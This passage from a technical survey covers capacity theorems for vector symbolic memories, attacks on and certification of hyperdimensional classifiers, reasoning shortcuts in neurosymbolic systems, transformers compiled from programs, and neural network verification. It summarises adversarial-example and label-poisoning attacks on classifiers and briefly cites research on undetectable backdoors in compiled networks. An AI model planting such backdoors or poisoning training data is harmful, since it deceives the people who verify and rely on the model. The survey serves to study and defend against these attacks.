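Gallant and Okaywe's formula is accurate when errors are rare. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, derive one that also works when they are common. If the clean-up list has N symbols, the chance of retrieving the right one from a bundle of K is

p = ∫ φ(h) [Φ(h + s)]^(N−1) dh, with s = √(D/K)

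Here φ is the normal density and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. The variable h is the noise in the right symbol's score, and the term in brackets is the chance that one wrong symbol scores lower. Raising that term to the power N − 1 gives the chance that all the wrong symbols score lower.

The derivation assumes that all vector components are drawn independently from the same distribution. It also requires that binding preserve their mean and variance, and that repeated binding not return a vector to its starting point too soon. Under these conditions, accuracy in a large bundle depends only on N and the ratio of D to K, so the multiplication scheme with ±1 vectors and Plate's circular convolution perform equally well. Simulations of both match the formula. Frady and colleagues also trained a network to find better vectors than random ones. It learned to recall the sequence, but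 never more accurately than the formula predicts for random vectors.

They also calculated that the most information that can be recovered from a bundle is about half a bit per component for long symbol lists, and nearly 0.4 bits for a list of 27 symbols. Plate's approximation had given about a quarter of that. However, the maximum occurs when the memory is so full that lookups often fail, so a designer who needs reliable lookups has to accept a lower figure.

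This theory still relies on the normal approximation. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, prove bounds without it, again for independent random vectors. For plain sums of ±1 vectors, they show how many components are enough to calculate the exact overlap of two sets from their bundles. If the system makes M such comparisons and may fail with probability δ, D has to grow in proportion to

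n log(M/δ)

where n is the largest product of the two set sizes in any comparison. Testing whether one symbol belongs to a set of K is the special case n = K, which agrees with the calculation above. The bounds leave out constant factors, so they show how the required length grows but don't give a length for a particular design.

Binding makes the guarantee's bound larger. If every term in a bundle is a product of k vectors, the bound contains a factor of C^(k log k), for some constant C, and a logarithm raised to the power k + 1. For role–filler pairs, k is 2, so the logarithm is only cubed. But putting one record inside another multiplies each of the inner record's terms by another role, so k increases with the depth of nesting. The bound grows so quickly with k that the theorem is useful only for shallow structures.

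Rounding causes a more serious problem. To save memory, some designs turn every component of a bundle back into +1 or −1. If the system does this once, after adding ten vectors, each of them still agrees with the result in about 62% of components, against 50% for an unrelated vector. But if it adds the vectors one at a time and rounds after each addition, Clarkson and colleagues prove that the first of r vectors agrees with the result in an expected fraction of

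1/2 + 1/2^r

of the components. For ten vectors that is 50.1%, which nobody could distinguish from chance without vectors of around a million components. Both procedures appear in a design as "bundling", so an engineer who wants to use the theorem has to check which one the code performs.

### A guarantee for one particular list

All these results give probabilities over random draws of the vectors. To verify a system, an engineer has to determine whether the list already drawn works for every set of symbols, not just most of them.

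Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2022), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, give a condition that the engineer can check by computing the dot product of every pair of different vectors on the list. If none exceeds D/(2s) in absolute value, the system can decode every set of up to s symbols perfectly by accepting exactly those that score above D/2. For ±1 vectors, this follows because a symbol outside the set scores at most s × D/(2s) = D/2, while a symbol in the set scores at least D − (s − 1) × D/(2s), which is more than D/2.

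For the list of 1,020 vectors in the earlier example, this means checking 519,690 pairs, which takes a computer seconds. With 900 components, such a list would usually pass only for sets of up to three symbols. To be reasonably sure of passing for sets of 20, the designer would need about 48,000 components, more than fifty times as many. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a list can fail the check and still work well. The 900-component vectors decode almost all sets of 20 correctly, while a list that passes the check is guaranteed to decode all of them.

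If the dot products are well below the limit, the bundle can tolerate some damage. Thomas and colleagues extend the guarantee to damage of limited size, including damage by an attacker who knows the whole list.

### Long calculations

A program reads its memory many times. If each of 50 independent reads succeeds with probability 98%, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%.

A modest increase in vector length fixes this, because the error rate falls exponentially as D grows. For a 98% chance that all 50 reads succeed, each read can fail only about once in 2,500 attempts. With 20 vectors in the bundle and 1,000 others on the list, this takes about 1,180 components, compared with 880 for a 2% error rate on a single read.

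Reads in a real system are often not independent. A system that reads the same bundle with the same list 50 times gets the same result each time, so if the first read is right, the rest are too. Noise also accumulates from step to step until the answer is lost, unless the system cleans up between steps. Clean-up replaces the noisy vector with the exact vector for a symbol. If that symbol is the wrong one, nothing in the later arithmetic distinguishes it from a correct result.

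### Factoring and learned vectors

Resonator networks, which split a product of several vectors into its factors, have no comparable theorem. Kent, Frady and colleagues (2020) report in *Resonator Networks, 2* that a network almost always converges if the number of possible combinations is not too large for the length of the vectors. They have not proved that it must, and it can instead cycle or wander without settling. They present the missing guarantee as a trade-off, because resonator networks solved much larger problems than the alternatives they tested, some of which are guaranteed to converge.

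A designer can compensate for the missing theorem by checking the network's answer instead of its search. If the network proposes factors a, b and c, multiplying them takes D steps per factor and shows whether they give the original product. With three lists of 100 random vectors and 1,000 components, it is practically impossible for two different combinations to give the same product, so factors that pass the check are almost certainly correct. The network may still fail to find an answer, but the system can reject any wrong answer it proposes. This check only works on a clean product. If the product is one term in a bundle, the system can only measure how similar the proposed answer is to the bundle, so its judgment is again subject to statistical error.

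The capacity theorems also fail when vectors are related, as learned vectors usually are. Gallant and Okaywe want similar objects to have similar vectors because this helps a learning algorithm generalise, but they acknowledge that it makes symbols harder to tell apart. Suppose DOG is in the 20-vector bundle, WOLF is not, and the dot product of their vectors is half the maximum. WOLF then has about a 0.7% chance of outscoring any given one of the other 19 members, compared with less than one in a million for an unrelated symbol. Reducing WOLF's chance to that of an unrelated symbol would take roughly four times as many vector components.

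Thomas and colleagues' pairwise check doesn't depend on where the vectors came from, so an engineer can apply it to a learned list of vectors of equal length. But related vectors have large dot products, so such a list will pass only for small sets. The list also has to be fixed before anyone can check it. If a trained network produces a new vector for every image, there is no finite list of pairs to check.

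### Classifiers made of random vectors

Everything so far assumes that the inputs are already symbols, so a system must first convert images and recordings into symbols. One popular kind of classifier does this using only random vectors, a method its engineers usually call hyperdimensional computing.

For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the designer picks a random vector for each of the 784 positions and for each shade of grey. The system binds each pixel's position vector to its shade vector and adds up the 784 products to get a vector for the whole image. To train the system, the designer adds up the vectors of the training images in each class. To classify a new image, the system finds the class vector most similar to the image's vector.

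Each of these steps is transparent, and the capacity theorems apply to some of them. But none of the theorems covers whether the class vector for 4 resembles the vectors of all handwritten 4s, because nobody has precisely defined which images are 4s.

Thapa, Ma and Jiao (2021), in *HDXplore*, looked for errors without using labels. They trained three classifiers, each about 81% accurate, on the same 30,000 MNIST digits, giving each different random vectors, and searched for images on which the three disagreed. Whenever the classifiers disagree, at least one must be wrong. The search found 966 disagreements among 30,000 further images, and about 4,000 more after the images were distorted by adding noise, reducing the brightness or warping the shapes.

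These disagreements account for only a small part of the errors. Each classifier is 81% accurate, so it gets about 1,900 of the 10,000 test images wrong, but the three disagreed on only 296 images. All three therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 1,600 images. Drawing new random vectors doesn't remove these errors, because they come from the method all three share.

The researchers retrained on the disagreements by subtracting each misclassified image's vector from the wrong class and adding it to the right one. When they searched for new disagreements in each round, accuracy rose to as much as 90% over 40 rounds. With a fixed set of images, it improved at first and then fell sharply.

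In *HDTest*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021) attacked a classifier with an accuracy of about 90%. Their program makes small random changes to an image, keeps the three versions that have moved furthest from the predicted class's vector, and repeats until the prediction changes. It produced about 400 misclassified images a minute on an ordinary desktop computer. Shifting the whole image by an average of about four pixels was enough to change the prediction, and so was noise that people would barely notice. The researchers then retrained the classifier on some of the altered images and attacked it with the rest, which reduced the success rate by more than 20%, from 100%.

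The encoding helps explain why small changes have such large effects. Both classifiers use an independent random vector for each shade of grey, so the vectors for two neighbouring shades are as unrelated as those for black and white. If faint noise shifts every pixel by one shade, the picture looks the same, but all 784 terms in the sum change to unrelated vectors.

An attacker can also interfere with the training data. In *PoisonHD*, Wang and Jiao changed the labels of the training examples that the classifier was most confident about, which did far more damage than changing labels at random. *Robust Hyperdimensional Computing Against Cyber Attacks and Hardware Errors*, a survey of such attacks by Ma, Zhang and Jiao (2023), reports that flipping 15% of the labels reduced accuracy by up to 30% on tasks with two classes. A defence that compares the training examples with a separate, trusted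 set kept the loss below 3%, but it works only if the attacker can't reach that set.

The survey also covers attacks on speech and text. One attack on a classifier of spoken letters succeeded up to 85.7% of the time. In tests on text, a hyperdimensional classifier withstood changes to single characters better than ordinary neural networks did, but was less robust to the replacement of whole words. According to the survey, the transparency of the algebra also creates a risk, because anyone who obtains an encoded vector and the list of base vectors can unbind the original input, which might be a medical record.

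Hyperdimensional systems are often called robust, and these results are compatible with that description because it usually refers to tolerance of faulty memory. In Frady and colleagues' theory, randomly flipping 10% of the signs in a stored bundle affects retrieval about as much as removing 36% of the components, and a designer can compensate with longer vectors. But memory faults occur after the image has been encoded as a vector. Longer vectors don't help if the encoding turns a change in the image itself into a large change in the vector.

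### Certifying the classifier

Retraining makes known attacks less successful but doesn't rule out others. In *Achieving Certified Robustness for Brain-Inspired Low-Dimensional Computing Classifiers*, Yang, Duan and colleagues use interval bound propagation, a method developed for ordinary neural networks, to look for a proof that covers every small change to an image. They let each pixel vary within a fixed range, calculate the resulting range for every value in the network, and check whether the lowest possible score for the right class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class. If it is, no change within the allowed range can alter the answer.

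Yang and colleagues also use the calculation in training, penalising the network for its worst possible score as well as its actual one. A strong attack with full access to the weights fooled the normally trained classifier on every image it had classified correctly, changing each pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). After this certified training, the attack succeeded less than 0.1% of the time, even though it could make changes as large as those allowed in training, which went up to 0.1.

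Normal training gave about 93% accuracy on MNIST, and accuracy fell as the researchers trained the classifier to withstand larger changes. A classifier trained for changes of 0.02 was still vulnerable to changes of 0.04. The system is also a trained network, quite different from the hyperdimensional classifiers that HDXplore and HDTest attacked. It keeps their layout but replaces their long random vectors with learned ones, which have 4 components for a shade and 64 for an image. Its designers describe it as equivalent to a small neural network.

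Yeung, Barkam and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz-based robustness estimation for hyperdimensional learning*, keep the random encoding. Suppose there are two classes, with class vectors C₁ and C₂, and φ(x) is the vector for an input x. The classifier chooses between them according to the sign of

r(x) = ⟨C₁ − C₂, φ(x)⟩

Suppose r changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, where L is a Lipschitz constant. If r(q) is 6 and L is 3, changing the input by less than 2 changes r by less than 6, so r stays positive and the prediction stays the same. In general, changing q by less than |r(q)|/L cannot change the prediction.

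The proof is simple, but the method requires a value for L. The best choice is the steepest slope of r, and finding it means searching the entire input space. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they can find only local maxima. If a steeper slope exists elsewhere, the calculated safe distance is too large, so their figures are estimates rather than guarantees. They also offer a more cautious formula that multiplies the length of C₁ − C₂ by a constant α that depends only on the encoding. This makes the search easier, but it still isn't guaranteed to succeed.

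For the encoding they test, a strict value is available. It multiplies the input by a random matrix M to get a list of angles, and represents each angle by a point on a circle of radius 1. Two points on that circle are never further apart than the difference between their angles, so

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖M(x − y)‖ ≤ m‖x − y‖

where m is the largest singular value of M, the greatest factor by which M can stretch a vector. Standard software calculates m directly, and using it for α makes the safe distance a real guarantee, apart from rounding errors in the computer.

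Yeung and colleagues tested their method on one- and two-dimensional synthetic data, where they could measure the true distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction. Both Lipschitz estimates were generally below this distance, as they should be, but a simple estimate from the slope at q was often far too high. They then applied the method to telling handwritten 1s from 2s, using 10,000-component vectors. Adjusting the spread of the random numbers in M increased the average safe distance without reducing accuracy.

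This method also comes from research on ordinary networks. Random encodings have one small advantage, since an engineer can calculate α once and reuse it for any training set. Otherwise, verifying a hyperdimensional image classifier takes the same tools as verifying a trained network, and those tools prove the same limited claim, robustness near a given image.

### Correct rules, wrong symbols

Another way to handle real inputs is to build a neurosymbolic system, in which a trained network recognises symbols and passes them to a hand-written program. The program can be provably correct. Labelling every symbol by hand is expensive, so the training data often contain only the program's final answers, and the network has to learn the symbols without labels for them.

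*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) studies a failure of this arrangement that it calls a reasoning shortcut. The network learns symbols that satisfy every rule and give the right answer to every training example, but don't mean what the designers intended.

In one small example, a network takes one picture of a handwritten digit at a time and outputs a digit from 0 to 9. An ordinary program then adds the outputs for two pictures. The training data consists of pairs of pictures with their correct sums, and every pair happens to contain one even and one odd digit.

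Let f(a) be the digit that the network outputs for a picture of a. Every training sum is correct if

f(a) + f(b) = a + b, for every even a and odd b

If the network reads even digits as too high by some amount c, it must read odd digits as too low by the same amount. Since its outputs have to stay between 0 and 9, c can only be 0 or 1. When c is 0, the network reads every digit correctly. When c is 1, it swaps neighbouring digits:

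| Picture | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

With the swapped digits, the system reads pictures of 2 and 5 as 3 and 4, which still add up to 7. It scores 100% on the training data and on any test that pairs an even digit with an odd one, although it misreads every digit. Given pictures of 2 and 4, it calculates 3 + 5 = 8 instead of 6. Its answer is off by exactly 2 for every pair of even digits and every pair of odd digits.

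The program does add correctly, so a proof of that would not reveal the problem. The capacity theorems for vector memories would not reveal it either. If the system stores its digits as random vectors, the vectors for 2 and 3 are equally random, so swapping them does not change any error rate. Certified robustness would also miss the problem, because a network can output 3 for a picture of a 2 and for every slightly altered copy of it.

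Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that must stop for both pedestrians and red lights. A network that confuses the two still makes the right decision every time. But if someone reuses its symbols in an ambulance, which is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when a pedestrian is in the road.

They trace shortcuts to the rules, the training data, the training objective and the design of the network. A designer can change any of these, and the digit example shows that some changes work better than others.

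- **Labelling some symbols.** Given the sums already in the training data, a single correctly labelled digit rules out the swap. In a larger problem, the designer may need labels for many symbols.
- **Adding tasks or examples.** Any sum of two even digits would also rule out the swap. So would most multiplications, since the network would turn 2 × 5 into 3 × 4. But 2 × 3 would not, because it becomes 3 × 2.
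- **Reconstructing the input.** The designer can train a second network to redraw each picture from its symbol. This prevents the first network from giving two different digits the same symbol, but it doesn't prevent the swap, because a network can learn to draw a 2 from the symbol 3 just as easily as from the symbol 2.
- **Reading objects separately.** If the network saw both pictures at once, it could output any two digits with the right total, which would allow many more shortcuts. The network in the example already reads each picture separately, and the swap remains.

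A designer who can't rule out a shortcut may at least be able to detect it. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several networks on the same task and encourage them to give the symbols different meanings. If the training data allow only one meaning for a symbol, the networks agree on it. In the digit example, some networks would read a picture correctly and others would read it as a different digit, so the designer could tell from their disagreement which pictures need labels.

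## What does compiling a program into a transformer guarantee?

In most neurosymbolic systems, the hand-written program runs as ordinary code beside the trained network. A designer can also compile a program into a transformer's weights, so that the transformer runs it. Engineers have long proved properties of programs, and compiling offers a way to carry those proofs over to a neural network.

### From program to weights

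A transformer keeps one vector for each position in its input. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its results to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention head in such a layer computes a query, a key and a value at every position. To update position i, the head scores each position j by the dot product of i's query and j's key. It turns the scores sⱼ into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values vⱼ:

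outputᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

This way of calculating the weights is called softmax. Theorists often use hard attention instead, which puts all the weight on the position with the highest score. Bollig explains that when several positions tie, a hard attention head either takes the leftmost or averages them all. After the attention layer, a feed-forward layer of ordinary neurons processes each position separately.

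In RASP, which Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021, the "select" operation compares a query at each position with the keys at all positions and records which pairs match. "Aggregate" then averages a value over the matching positions. Together they correspond to one attention head. Steps that use one position at a time, such as comparing two numbers stored there, correspond to a feed-forward layer. For example, a program can find what share of the brackets so far are opening ones by selecting every position up to the current one, giving "[" the value 1 and "]" the value 0, and aggregating. After "[[]" the result is 2/3.

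Feed-forward layers can make exact yes-or-no decisions about whole numbers. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, test whether an integer z has reached a threshold θ with two ReLU neurons:

[z ≥ θ] = ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)

If z equals θ, this gives 1 − 0 = 1. If z is 5 above θ, it gives 6 − 5 = 1, and if z is at least 1 below θ, both terms are 0. But if rounding has changed z to θ − 0.5, the result is 0.5, which is neither yes (1) nor no (0).

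Tracr, the 2023 compiler by David Lindner and colleagues, sets all these weights automatically. It gives each variable in a RASP program its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable. A variable with a few possible values, such as a letter, gets one direction per value, while a numerical variable gets only one. Each head or feed-forward layer reads only the directions of its inputs and writes only to those of its output. There is no superposition, so anyone with the compiler's list of directions can read every variable at every step.

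Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, report that one construction with this layout needs a width of two dimensions per program variable plus a constant, and note that using nearly perpendicular directions might reduce it. Newer constructions also keep values separate. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026), each line of the program has its own group of attention heads, which write what they retrieve into separate parts of the residual stream.

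### Balanced brackets in four lines

C-RASP, or Counting RASP, is a version of the language built around counting. At position i, the expression #(P) is the number of positions up to and including i at which P is true. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, use it to recognise strings in which every bracket is properly closed. With shorter names for the variables, their program is:

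1. L := #( [ )
2. R := #( ] )
3. V := L < R
4. D := (#(V) = 0) and (L = R)

L and R count the opening and closing brackets so far. V is true wherever R exceeds L, which never happens in a balanced string. D is true if V has been false at every position so far and L equals R. The program accepts a string if D is true at the last position.

The string "[]][" has two brackets of each kind but isn't balanced:

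| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | [ | ] | ] | [ |
| L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| V | false | false | **true** | false |
| #(V) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | false | true | false | false |

D is true at position 2 because "[]" is balanced. The closing bracket at position 3 has no matching opening bracket, so the violation count stays at 1 from then on. At position 4 the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal again, but D is false because of the earlier violation, and the program rejects the string.

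An attention head computes averages, so it can't count directly. If it gives all i positions equal weight, it produces L/i and R/i. These are enough for line 3, because L/i < R/i exactly when L < R.

C-RASP can't express some tasks, such as parity, which means checking whether a string contains an even number of a's. It can test whether a position number is even, but not whether a count is. When Jiang and colleagues searched for C-RASP programs for parity and other tasks outside the language, the best programs they found got less than 80% of the training examples right. *ALTA* (2025) adds loops to RASP, and its compiler can produce a transformer that computes parity for inputs of any length. However, transformers have great difficulty learning parity from data. Researchers conjecture that C-RASP covers all the tasks that transformers can learn on short inputs and then perform on longer ones,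 so its omissions may make it a better model of trained transformers.

### Checking strings of every length

To prove something about all strings, Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems. Every Lustre variable is an endless stream of values, one per time step. The count of violations becomes two lines:

N = if V then 1 else 0

C = (0 -> pre(C)) + N

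Here "pre" fetches the previous value and the arrow supplies a 0 at the start. The translation also adds an end marker to show where the string stops, since a Lustre stream never ends. A program called Kind 2 then tries to prove that a stated condition holds at every step for every input.

Suppose a designer wants to know that the bracket program accepts only strings of even length. This is a question of inclusion, namely whether a second program, which accepts all strings of even length, accepts every string the first one does. At every position i, L + R = i, because this is true at the first position and each further bracket adds 1 to both sides. Wherever D is true, L equals R, so i = 2L, which is even. Kind 2 uses automatic solvers for logic and arithmetic to search for inductive arguments like this one. If the condition is false, Kind 2 can return a string that violates it.

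The same method can check whether two programs accept exactly the same strings, or whether a program accepts no strings. Jiang and colleagues used the equivalence check to simplify programs. Their software generates a small candidate program and uses Kind 2 to check whether it is equivalent to a reference program. If Kind 2 finds a counterexample, the software adds it to its list of examples and generates another candidate. With a 300-second limit, it found a provably equivalent program for 15 of 18 benchmark languages. Kind 2 accounted for 10 to 91 seconds of the running time.

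On the bracket benchmark, searching with examples alone took four seconds and produced a program that was right on 99.5% of the test strings. With counterexamples from Kind 2, the search took 21 rounds and 69 seconds, but the resulting program is proven right on every string.

In a second experiment, the software had to fit a set of examples while accepting only strings that a given specification allows. It succeeded on 11 of the 18 languages.

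No tool can verify every program. Even whether a C-RASP program recognises a trivial language is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer correctly in all cases. Verifying transformers in general is also undecidable. For ordinary networks with a fixed number of inputs, verification is decidable but can take impractically long.

These proofs also cover a transformer compiled from the program, but not one trained on the same task. Jiang and colleagues know of no practical way to translate a trained transformer into C-RASP, although *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovers programs in a related language from small trained models.

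### A computer inside a transformer

A designer who compiles an interpreter into the weights doesn't have to compile each new program. In 2023 Angeliki Giannou and colleagues built a looped transformer, whose output becomes its next input, that runs programs written with a single type of instruction. The instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different line if the result isn't positive. With enough memory, this instruction is sufficient for any computation.

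*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends the design to 22 instructions in eight layers. A fixed table of numbers holds both the program and its data, and each pass through the layers executes one instruction. One layer fetches the instruction, the next reads its operands, and a later one subtracts. Because the program is in the table, the same 4.7 million weights can run any program that fits. Turkcan wrote a compiler for a subset of C and used it to run a Sudoku solver and the game Snake.

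In March 2026 the company Percepta announced a transformer that works more like a language model. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes it as an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that C compiles to. The network has seven layers and 36-dimensional vectors. It can't erase anything it has written, so it records the computation as a growing list of tokens. To add 3 and 5, it writes one line that puts 3 on a stack, a second that puts 5 on top, and a third that replaces both with 8. When it needs a stored value, an attention head retrieves it from the list.

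An ordinary head has to score every earlier token, so each step takes longer than the last. Percepta's heads use keys and queries with only two components, which allows a much faster search. In one version of the scheme, a value stored at address j has the key (2j, −j²), and a lookup of address i uses the query (i, 1). Their dot product is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is highest when j = i. The keys are points on a curve, and the scores rise along it to a single peak and then fall. The search can therefore discard a fixed fraction of the points at each step, as when looking up a word in a dictionary. With a million entries, repeated halving takes about 20 steps instead of a million comparisons. Percepta reports runs of millions of correct steps at more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. A compiled Sudoku solver running inside the transformer solved a famously hard puzzle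 in under three minutes.

Percepta compiled these weights, though readers disagreed about whether it had compiled or trained them. Turkcan's project page lists them as "constructed or trained, unspecified". Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter", but the next sentence of the post refers to "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights", and the description of Percepta's public code is "Compile programs directly into transformer weights".

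*Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, on austegard.com, describes how a software architect with no background in machine learning research had an AI agent rebuild the system from Percepta's post, without its code or weights. The rebuilt system had 12 instructions and 964 compiled parameters, and its output matched a conventional interpreter's token for token on every test program. The project's code, *llm as computer*, has since grown to 55 instructions.

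The agent also spent five of the project's 13 phases trying to train a transformer to do the same job. The trained model learned to fetch the right two numbers but not to add them reliably, and at best it produced 39 perfect runs out of 50. Compiling the weights worked immediately, so the architecture could represent the solution, but training had failed to find it.

### What the guarantee depends on

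Tzamos claims a universal guarantee that if the compiled solver is correct, the transformer's execution of it is too. This holds for a running network only if several other things are also correct.

The guarantee depends partly on the compiler. Turkcan proves that Loom's subtraction layer is correct for numbers of any fixed length, and also tested it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. The evidence for the whole machine is that it passed all 111 tests. Some of its instructions also work only under conditions that nothing enforces. For example, one instruction searches memory for a value and returns its address. If the value occurs twice, attention splits between the two places and returns a blend of their addresses, which isn't a valid address. Loom's compiler doesn't check for such duplicates. An attacker could also tamper with compilation. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), which compiles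 exact circuits into a pretrained model, cites research on backdoors in compiled networks that tests of inputs and outputs can't detect.

Limited numerical precision can make a correctly constructed network give wrong answers. Many language models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16. Chawla and Dhiman point out that it represents every whole number up to 256 exactly, but not every larger one. For example, 257 rounds to 256. Suppose a compiled bracket checker stores its counts in this format and reads 257 opening brackets followed by 256 closing ones. Both counts are stored as 256, so they match, and the network accepts a string that the program rejects.

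The two-component keys have the same problem at larger addresses. In 32-bit arithmetic, a lookup of address 5,000 gives a score of 25,000,000. The scores for 4,999 and 5,001 should be one lower, but rounding makes them 25,000,000 too. Because the three scores tie, the head returns the average of three unrelated values. A designer can avoid this with 64-bit numbers or a different encoding, but a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not show that a fix is needed.

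Softmax adds a small error because it never gives a wrong position a weight of exactly zero. When Loom fetches an instruction, the ten addresses that differ from the correct one by a single bit together receive about a hundred-millionth of the weight. Loom stores each bit as +1 or −1, and its last layer resets any value within 0.1 of either number to exactly that number. A full proof would have to show that the errors from all the other layers never add up to more than 0.1.

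Chawla and Dhiman designed their circuit to rule out rounding errors. They trained a small story-writing network with small integer weights and limited the number of inputs to each neuron. In the first layer, 24 inputs each contribute between −7 and 7, so the sum always lies between −168 and 168, well inside the range where the arithmetic is exact. They then compiled this network into extra layers of a larger language model. The restrictions made the small network worse at predicting text. It needed 1.145 bits per character, compared with 0.894 for an unrestricted small model.

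Many constructions work only up to a certain input length. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a tiny transformer that evaluates logical formulas by passing information from each cell to the next. It marks positions by angles 30 degrees apart, so the thirteenth position has the same angle as the first, and an attention head meant to attend to one would attend to both. The network also makes only ten passes, which limits how far information can travel. Loom's default version holds up to 928 instructions and 64 eight-bit numbers. Percepta's token list grows by up to five tokens per instruction, so a million instructions can fill a context of five million tokens.

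The last assumption is that the program does what people want. If a designer left out line 3 of the bracket program, so that it checked only whether L = R, the program would accept "][". Kind 2 could still prove a second program equivalent to it, and a perfect compiler would put the mistake into the weights.

### Why not just run the program?

An ordinary computer can run the same program far faster, with the same correctness proof and none of the assumptions about attention. Percepta's transformer generates 30,000 tokens a second and needs up to five tokens per instruction, so it may execute as few as 6,000 instructions a second, while one core of an ordinary processor executes billions. Loom takes about 10 milliseconds per instruction on a gaming graphics card, so each tick of the game Snake takes nearly a second. QwenPU, a processor compiled into a Qwen language model, needs about 25,000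 tokens to produce one character of a story.

Tzamos replies that a transformer executing the program itself writes out every step, whereas a model that calls an outside tool receives only the answer. But an ordinary interpreter can also log its steps, and a language model can take that log as input.

A better reason, given in the reconstruction's write-up, is that people could train a compiled program together with the network around it. Training requires calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error, which is possible for a transformer but not for a conventional program. Hard attention limits this benefit because a small change in a query usually leaves the head attending to the same position, so the calculation doesn't show whether attending to another position would reduce the error. Tzamos suggests applying softmax to the few highest-scoring positions instead.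 A proof about the compiled weights no longer applies once training changes them, so a designer who wants to keep the proof has to freeze those weights.

Chawla and Dhiman compile for a practical reason, which is that a compiled component travels in the same file as the language model and needs no separate service. Compiling their story writer directly, without a processor in between, also reduced the tokens needed per character from 25,000 to one. They acknowledge that a separate program can run locally too. For assurance alone, the objection holds, because compiling adds assumptions to the proof without removing any.

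Compiled transformers are useful for testing the methods researchers use on trained ones. An explanation of a trained network is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer, but researchers know which algorithm a compiled network uses because they wrote it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests a method for deciding whether two networks use the same algorithm. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva compiled each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it with different weights and layouts. Their method compares the networks' internal vectors and gives a score near 1 if it can't tell two sets of variants apart. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average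 against each other and 0.01 against the counting programs.

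## What can be proved about a trained network and its circuits?

A trained network has no source program to check, so any proof about it has to start from its weights. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the task as a search. Given a network f, a condition ψ_in on its input and a description ψ_out of unsafe outputs, a verifier has to decide whether

∃x: ψ_in(x) and ψ_out(f(x))

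Such an x is a counterexample to the specification. For a picture x₀ of a 5, ψ_in could require every pixel to stay within 0.01 of its value in x₀, and ψ_out could require a digit other than 5 to get the highest score.

### Exact answers

A ReLU neuron either passes its total on unchanged or outputs zero. For any one combination of these behaviors across its neurons, the network is a single linear function on a region defined by linear inequalities. If ψ_in and ψ_out are also linear, searching that region for a counterexample is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. A verifier can therefore get an exact answer by checking every combination, but n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with only 300 neurons.

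Many of these combinations can't occur, and a good verifier skips most of them. In the worst case, though, the problem is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed solution quickly (here, by solving one linear program), and a fast method for solving every case could be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody knows whether such a method exists.

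Guy Katz and colleagues proved the hardness result in 2017 by turning logic puzzles into networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that uses the same idea. Each starts from a 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the puzzle is to make every clause true at once. The network's inputs lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true). One neuron for this clause can compute

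ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more neurons per variable can compute ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1), which is 0 only if xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. An input for which all these values are 0 solves the puzzle, so anyone who can verify every ReLU network can solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

Worst cases aren't necessarily typical. The test set contains 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved them all.

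### Why bounds are loose

Most verifiers begin by calculating a range for each neuron, layer by layer, which takes less computation than case-splitting. The simplest version is interval bound propagation, the method that certified the low-dimensional classifier described earlier.

Interval propagation can give loose bounds because it ignores how neurons depend on each other. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for an input x between −1 and 1 always outputs 0, but interval propagation gives each ReLU the range [0, 1] and their difference the range [−1, 1]. This range is correct but too wide to prove even that the output stays below 0.9. In a deep network, the looseness compounds from layer to layer.

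Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2 or falls below the line x/2. The difference between the two neurons is therefore at most

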